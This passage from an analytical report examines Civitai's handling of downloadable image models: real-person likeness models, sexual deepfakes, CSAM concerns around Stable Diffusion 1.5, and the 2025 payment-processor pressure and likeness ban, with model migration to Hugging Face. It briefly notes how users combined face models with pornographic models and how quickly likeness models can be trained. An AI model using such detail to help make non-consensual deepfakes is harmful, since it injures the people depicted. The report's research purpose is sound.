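The downloadable models remained the largest gap. Portnoff was most concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its many variations. Thiel's 2023 research, some of it with Portnoff, had established that this model could produce AI-generated CSAM and that its training data had included CSAM. According to a Thorn analysis that Portnoff and Simpson cite, by November 2024 it was the most popular base model among offenders on the parts of the dark web devoted to child sexual abuse. Civitai said in early 2025 that it had applied its SPM approach to one series of models and was testing it on the rest of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family. Its position had not changed by April. It had restricted certain other models to the on-site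 generator, where its filters and SPMs applied.

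## Downloadable models and the ban of 2025

Downloads also weakened Civitai's rules on real people. The company could refuse a sexual prompt about an actress on its own generator and take down a sexual picture of her, but it let anyone download a model of her face. A reporter for 404 Media joined online groups devoted to sexual deepfakes and repeatedly saw members combine a face model with a pornographic model, on their own or rented computers, and post the results to porn sites, Telegram and social media.

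Civitai accepted any model of a real person if its sample images were mild, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as a loophole. One maker wrote in a model's description that the training pictures were explicit and that the output tended to be explicit too.

Gorwa and Veale are somewhat more forgiving. They regard some of the cases that 404 Media found as obvious enforcement failures, such as Civitai's slowness in removing models tuned to depict celebrities nude. But they think even companies with more resources would struggle to detect a model's purpose when makers hide it in the way they train the model. They also describe a harm that no rule about finished images addresses. Many makers of pornographic models trained them on pictures copied without consent from Reddit communities, including some where people posted amateur pictures of themselves.

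### Maier's defence

In his December 2023 interview, Maier mainly defended the value of open models. He told Goldman that hobbyists had pushed the technology forward, "perhaps even further than Stability", the well-funded company behind Stable Diffusion. On the same grounds, he claimed that explicit images had improved everybody's pictures. He argued that a model that draws one part of the body badly may draw others badly too, because the numbers inside it affect each other.

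He also said that "bad actors" accounted for a very small portion of activity on the site and were "making us an easy target". Civitai had Three Strikes and Zero Tolerance policies to deal with them, and he did not want to spoil the site for everyone else.

Later counts partly support him. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 members had uploaded a model labelled "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, fewer than one in a thousand of the three million people registered a year earlier. However, few members publish models at all. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) counted only about 11,600 who had done so by mid-December 2023. People had also downloaded the "Celebrity" models almost 15 million times, so a small group can supply a large audience. Uploading or downloading such a model doesn't prove bad intent, so neither the uploader count nor the download count shows how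 many bad actors there were.

Maier acknowledged that it was hard to build an AI community while preventing misuse. According to Best of AI, a website that summarised the article based on this interview, Civitai could not control how people used a model after downloading it or moving it to another site. That is correct, but the company could still decide which files to offer. It later restricted certain other models to its generator, where its filters applied, and it could have done the same with models of real people.

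### How much of the site was sexual

Maier claimed that less than 20% of posted content was rated PG-13 or above, partly in reply to 404 Media, which had used a figure of 60%. He objected that the 60% figure came from 50,000 images and dated from June 2023, when the on-site generator was still in internal testing. Counts of more images also gave figures far above his.

| Source | What was counted | Date | Share |
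|---|---|---|---|
| Maier | Posted content rated PG-13 or above, with no published data | December 2023 | under 20% |
| 404 Media | Images not safe for work, from 50,000 | June 2023 | 60% |
| Earlier study cited by Wagner and Cetinic | Images rated above PG | October 2023 | 56% |
| Wei and colleagues | Images with at least one tag related to sexual or other mature content, from 2.7 million | up to 15 December 2023 | 72% |
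| Wagner and Cetinic | Images rated above PG, from 40 million | January 2023 | 41% |
| Wagner and Cetinic | Images rated above PG, from the same 40 million | December 2024 | 80% |

The count by Wei and colleagues is the least comparable, because a single tag was enough to include an image. The ratings are also biased. Wagner and Cetinic warn that rating software wrongly classes pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, and they found about six women for every man in a sample of Civitai's images. But these were Civitai's own ratings, and the cut-off seems to match Maier's.

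Maier may have been thinking of everything the generator produced, since he gave the percentage alongside its daily output, most of which users never posted. If he meant posted content, as he said, his figure is very hard to reconcile with the others.

### Three counts of real-person models

Wei and colleagues provide the best picture of the site around the time of the bounty reports. They collected data on all 87,042 models that were public on 15 December 2023 and found that Civitai had flagged 13,516 of them, or 15.5%, as depicting real people. Members had used these models less, posting an average of 11 images per model compared with 28 for the rest.

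They also found that members seldom combined real-person models with models flagged for mature content in the images they posted on Civitai. This is compatible with 404 Media's account, because Civitai banned those pictures and people who made them had good reason to post them elsewhere. Members could also make sexual images without a pornographic model. About 37% of the images classed as not safe for work came from models without that label, and the sexual content came from the prompt.

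Some pictures of this kind reached the site. Civitai's software labelled almost 10% of the roughly 51,000 images made with models of actresses as not safe for work. The label is broad and doesn't prove an image was explicit, but many of these pictures were probably at least "suggestive", which was enough to break the Real People Policy.

Wagner and Cetinic used the same kind of flag a year later and found that on 19 January 2025 it covered 33,804 of the site's 221,304 add-ons, or 15.3%. The two studies differ slightly in what they include, but the share had barely changed, while the number of real-person models had grown about two and a half times. The rules of 2023 and 2024 evidently did not reduce these models' share of the site.

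To find out who the models depicted, Wagner and Cetinic cleaned up the file names, including disguised ones, and used three language models to identify each person. They kept a result only if at least two gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers for women and public figures for men. The method works only for people with some public record, so it could not show how many private people had a model made of them.

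Hawkins and colleagues relied on makers' own labels and found 34,439 models marked "Celebrity". Almost 2,400 of these were uploaded in December 2024, the last month in the study. Uploads had jumped in August, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a base model that produced better pictures and was easy to adapt. By December, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs the researchers examined on Civitai were of real people. Some makers reported using as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, a LoRA could be finished in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

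One member had contributed 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while 1,397 members had contributed one each. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active makers could therefore slow the supply. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

### What tags reveal about use

Hawkins and colleagues also looked for signs of sexual intent in the tags. They found "sexy" on 4,998 of the "Celebrity" models, or 14.5%, but "nude" on only 77 and "nsfw" on 46. None of these numbers measures the share of models that people used for sexual images. Makers who knew the rules had good reason to leave out the more explicit tags, and makers may have added "sexy" to attract attention. Wagner and Cetinic suspect that popular tags made models easier to find, which would encourage makers to add them.

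The "Celebrity" label has errors, since makers could forget it or apply it to the wrong model. It also covered people who were not celebrities in any usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models had a tag referring to Instagram, and hundreds more referred to YouTube, Twitch or TikTok.

Download counts are no better as a measure of use, because a person can download hundreds of files without opening them or make thousands of pictures with just one. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not test what the models could produce. The most direct evidence that people used the models for sexual deepfakes is still 404 Media's observation of groups whose members did so, but it can't be used to estimate how common this was.

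### Payment processors and the ban

Civitai began tightening its content rules in the spring of 2025, under pressure from the companies that handled its card payments. On 23 April it banned several kinds of sexual content, including depictions of incest. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped members from earning money on it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still allowed models of real people.

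Despite these concessions, Civitai announced about four weeks later that its card processor was cutting it off, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card Processor*. From 23 May, members would be unable to buy Buzz or start new memberships. Since Buzz paid for image generation and bounties, this threatened much of the company's income.

On 22 May Civitai banned all likenesses of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) applied the ban to models and images of celebrities, influencers and private individuals at every rating, including PG. It also forbade fan art of a film character if the art showed the actor who had played the part. Uploaders could still reach their own files for "a short period of time" before Civitai removed them.

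Civitai said in the announcement that new "specialist payment partners" required the change before they would continue talks, and that it had to complete the change that week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier, and the European Union's AI Act.

The payment partners' demand explains the ban better than the laws do. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but only from 19 May 2026, according to the *Reminder* from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association. The AI Act, as Hawkins and colleagues describe it, requires providers to make AI-generated media identifiable. None of these rules seems to require a website to delete a work-safe portrait or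 the model that made it. The laws may still have made payment companies more nervous about the site.

Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai presented the ban mainly as regulatory compliance and did not acknowledge an ethical problem with the models. The company told members that it had "spoken at length about the value of likeness content" and that it was working with partners on ways to verify consent, which might allow some models of real people to return.

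### Where the models went

Users had started to archive Civitai's models when the company first disclosed the pressure from its payment processor. The ban made this more urgent, but Civitai made many files inaccessible sooner than the archivists expected, and one archivist told 404 Media that many thousands could not be saved. In a Telegram group for sexual deepfakes, a prolific maker complained that the removals "really affect me". The complaint is some evidence that the site had mattered to such people and that the ban caused them trouble, at least at first.

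In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. The reporter compared a list of models Civitai had removed, which Wagner and Cetinic had given him, with an index the archivists had built. The files had generic names on Hugging Face, so moderators and the people depicted would be unlikely to recognise them.

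Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies on Hugging Face were roughly a tenth of that number. The reporter could find only copies listed in the archivists' index, and nobody can count those on private computers. Still, most of the deleted models do not seem to have reappeared publicly within two months.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions, and it is unclear whether the files broke its rules. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a ban on content published without the consent of the people shown, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. A year later, Moon (2026) reported in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* that researchers had again found such models on the site.

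Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, examined eight model-sharing sites up to May 2026. They searched for models whose makers advertised a use that at least one major site prohibited or restricted, from pornography to copyright infringement. On one archive site, they found 997 such models that Civitai had removed but people could still obtain. This total covers every kind of model in the study, not only those of real people.

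Almost half the models that Wang and colleagues dated to April 2025 appeared on that archive on a single day, the 24th, just after Civitai tightened its rules. They interpret this as a mass migration, but it looks more like a bulk copy by archivists than a decision by thousands of makers to leave. The archive lists copies of files from other sites, and the number of new models of this kind on Civitai itself hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

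The researchers found only 935 models of real people across all eight sites, but they searched for words associated with harmful uses and would have missed most models titled with only a person's name. Their figure therefore does not mean that the tens of thousands counted a year earlier had shrunk to 935. They also do not say how many of the 935 were on Civitai, so their study cannot show how thoroughly the company enforced its ban.

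Civitai continued to host pornographic models after the ban, and anyone who had kept a real-person model from before it could still combine the two to make a sexual deepfake. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports a search of Civitai and Hugging Face, published seven months after the ban, for terms often associated with abusive images. The search returned more than 29,000 models, most notably on Civitai, where the researchers had limited it to models for mature content. The terms included ordinary words such as "realistic", so the total is weak evidence of how many makers intended abuse.

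New uploads are a harder problem for Civitai. 404 Media doubted that automated systems could recognise a model of someone who is not well known, and if the maker leaves out the person's name, moderators have little other evidence of who the model depicts.
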